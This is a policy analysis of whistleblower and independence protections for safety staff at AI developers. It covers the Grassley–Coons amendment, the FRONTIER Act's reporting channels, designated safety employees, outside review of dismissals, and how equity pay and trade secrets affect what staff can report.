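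In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote and report that it also covers contractors. That matters because Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warned that the original bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. Both pieces come from campaigners for whistleblower protection, but their claims are specific enough to check against the bill.

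### Whether the FRONTIER Act protects staff

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would license outside evaluators but does not prohibit retaliation against employees. It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, which did include whistleblower protections.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set up a confidential channel through which any "member of the public", presumably including a developer's employees, could report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public. A separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk would be open only to large developers, so an employee who foresaw an incident would have no dedicated channel for reporting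 it.

Confidentiality would help only while the employer could not guess who had reported. On a team of five, the details of an incident may reveal who reported it. The bill would limit who in the government could see the report, but it would give no remedy to an employee whose employer guessed correctly.

The bill would require the largest developers to give their licensed evaluator access to "personnel" as well as records, which would make some contact with outsiders a normal part of the job. A developer that blocked this access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The penalty protects the evaluator's investigation, but a developer could still allow an interview and then dismiss the employee for what they said in it.

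The bill could also weaken state protection. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers, including duties to disclose catastrophic risks and report incidents. General employment laws such as New York's would survive. California's ban on retaliation probably would too, since it concerns how developers treat staff. But if federal law displaced SB 53's disclosure duties, employees would have fewer violations of SB 53 to report, so the easier of their two grounds for protection would cover less. Adding the text of Grassley's amendment to the FRONTIER Act would fix most of this.

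### What a designated safety employee would need

A developer and a regulator could give a few employees a status like that of a unit member. It would make sense to start with the people who sign the assessments that release decisions depend on and those who lead investigations of serious incidents. Designating every safety researcher would be expensive and would subject much ordinary research to rules designed for formal findings.

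The developer would nominate each person, and the regulator would check the nominee's competence and approve the appointment within a fixed time, as the FAA does. The regulator could ask a designated employee whether the tests followed the developer's published framework, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and which doubts remain, and a second expert could check the answers. It could not ask the employee to certify that a model is safe, because no agreed standard exists.

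The appointment should list the employee's protected duties, including recording findings that managers dislike, refusing to sign an assessment, asking for more tests and answering an authorised evaluator's questions. The employee should have no conflicting duties, such as meeting a release target for a model they assess.

Written rules on outside contacts might have prevented much of the argument at OpenAI. The rules should name the organisations that staff may talk to and specify what information staff may share freely, what they may share with approval and what they may never share. Managers should have to answer requests for approval within, say, two working days. When an investigation raises questions the rules don't yet cover, someone should record interim permissions at the time. The company could tighten its rules at any time, but only for future conduct. Both sides could then settle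 disputes about permission by checking the record.

The employee also needs a government recipient with the technical knowledge to understand a report and the authority to act on it. California's attorney general can receive reports now, but the office is mainly a law-enforcement body. The Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act would be a better choice for technical concerns if Congress required the office to review staff reports and gave it experts to do so. Until then, a developer could promise in writing that designated employees may brief the government's own AI testers without asking permission.

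An independent reviewer from outside the company should also examine a dismissal before it becomes final. If the developer suspects a leak, it can cut off the employee's access to its systems the same day and keep paying their salary while the reviewer examines the evidence. Thirty days should usually be enough. The reviewer would decide whether a protected duty contributed to the dismissal and whether the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee should be able to see the allegations and answer them. Publishing a short statement of the outcome would let colleagues know which conduct the company had punished, without revealing the secrets involved.

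The table judges the safeguards by what developers and governments could apply to internal staff in late 2026.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules on outside contacts | Usable now | A developer can write them without a new law |
| Separation from product managers | Usable now | Someone without release targets can set pay and write appraisals |
| Direct reporting to government | Usable now | California and the EU already have recipients, though their coverage has gaps |
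| Re-checks of test results | Usable now | Embedded outside evaluators can repeat a sample |
| Retained authority | Usable if changed | The government can keep only a short list of decisions, whoever does the testing |
| Yearly anonymous survey | Usable if changed | Teams are small, so an outside body should pool the answers of several developers |
| Outside review of dismissals | Usable if changed | A developer can agree to it by contract, but only a law can compel it |
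| Rotation of assessors | Not yet usable | Too few people know each developer's models and tools |
| Formal designation and its withdrawal | Not yet usable | No US regulator has the power to appoint safety staff or remove them |

As with unit members, separation should apply to safety staff's careers, not to their technical work. A monitoring specialist can work every day alongside the teams that train models, as long as those teams' managers don't control the specialist's pay.

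### Equity, small teams and trade secrets

Pay at AI developers gives staff a larger incentive than most unit members have. Much of that pay is equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in stages. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After media coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel equity they had already earned.

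Unvested equity is a harder problem. A researcher might have a salary of $400,000 and equity worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after one year, she loses $3 million in unvested equity. If double back pay covered only salary, she would receive $800,000 for a year out of work, far less than she lost. A remedy should therefore restore the lost equity, and vesting should continue while an outside reviewer examines the dismissal.

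Equity may also affect findings even without threats, because a warning that delays a valuable model can reduce the assessor's wealth. A developer could pay designated employees more of their compensation in cash, or let them sell shares on a fixed schedule unrelated to releases. Paying them less overall would be a mistake, since the best researchers would avoid the role.

Small teams weaken several safeguards. If only three people at a company understand a monitoring method, dismissing one of them removes a third of the expertise and may leave nobody independent enough to check the others' work. Developers could reduce the problem by training a second person for each critical assessment and agreeing in advance which outside evaluator would step in. Such people are scarce, as developers will object, but a company that cannot spare a second person for an assessment has a weak basis for relying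 on the first person's conclusion.

Trade secrets are the developers' strongest reason for controlling whom their safety staff talk to, especially since safety researchers from different companies know each other well. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law, so a new statute should extend that immunity to reports of serious danger.

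A developer can reasonably require staff to contact evaluators through a secure channel that keeps a record, and forbid disappearing messages. But if managers can read the record at will, staff will be careful about what they tell an evaluator about those managers. An independent custodian could hold the record and open the relevant part only when there is evidence of a leak. Searches of personal phones need similar limits, because they could reveal messages an employee sent to a regulator or lawyer, along with anything improper.
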